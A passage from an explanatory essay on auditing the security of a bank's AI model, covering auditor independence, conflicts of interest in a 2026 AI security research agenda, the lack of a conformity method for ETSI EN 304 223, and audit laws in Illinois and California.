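The bank chooses the auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again, so she has a reason to be lenient. Companies have long had the same problem with financial audits and have ways to reduce it. The board's audit committee can appoint her, rather than leaving the choice to the team that runs the assistant. The bank can agree in advance on a fee that doesn't depend on what she finds, and change auditors every few years. Nobody who wrote the threat model or sold the bank its filter should take part in the audit.

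The last rule is hard to follow in a small market, because the firms that know most about attacking AI systems also sell advice, tests and audits. The agenda Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, with contributors from Irregular, RAND and other organisations, illustrates this. The experts they consulted ranked assessment and auditing protocols seventh in importance among all AI security priorities. The agenda calls for "protocols and tools to systematically audit and verify" the security of AI companies and systems, which implies that the existing ones aren't good enough.

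The paper's disclosure statement lists audit protocols among the recommendations that could expand the market for Irregular's audits. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings, and two of the authors co-founded the company and hold shares in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper. They received the full disclosure and had to assess whether the method could favour the authors with a conflict of interest.

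The disclosure is unusually thorough, but readers can't tell from it how the ranking would have turned out if someone else had designed the interviews. The underlying complaint doesn't depend on the ranking. Nearly a year after ETSI adopted EN 304 223, auditors still had no published method for assessing conformity with it, and anyone can verify that without trusting Irregular.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

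Some American states are legislating on AI audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. Neither is a security standard, and neither specifies how an auditor should test a filter.

A compulsory audit improves security only to the extent that the auditor has to examine security. An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan has to examine the theft of model weights only if the plan covers it. The bank might learn something about its supplier from such an audit, but nothing about the refunds and database permissions that the bank added itself.

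A register of auditors could help the bank find an auditor and check her background. But unless applicants have to prove their skills to be listed, an entry is no evidence that an auditor can recognise a weak test, so the bank should still ask to see one of her earlier reports.
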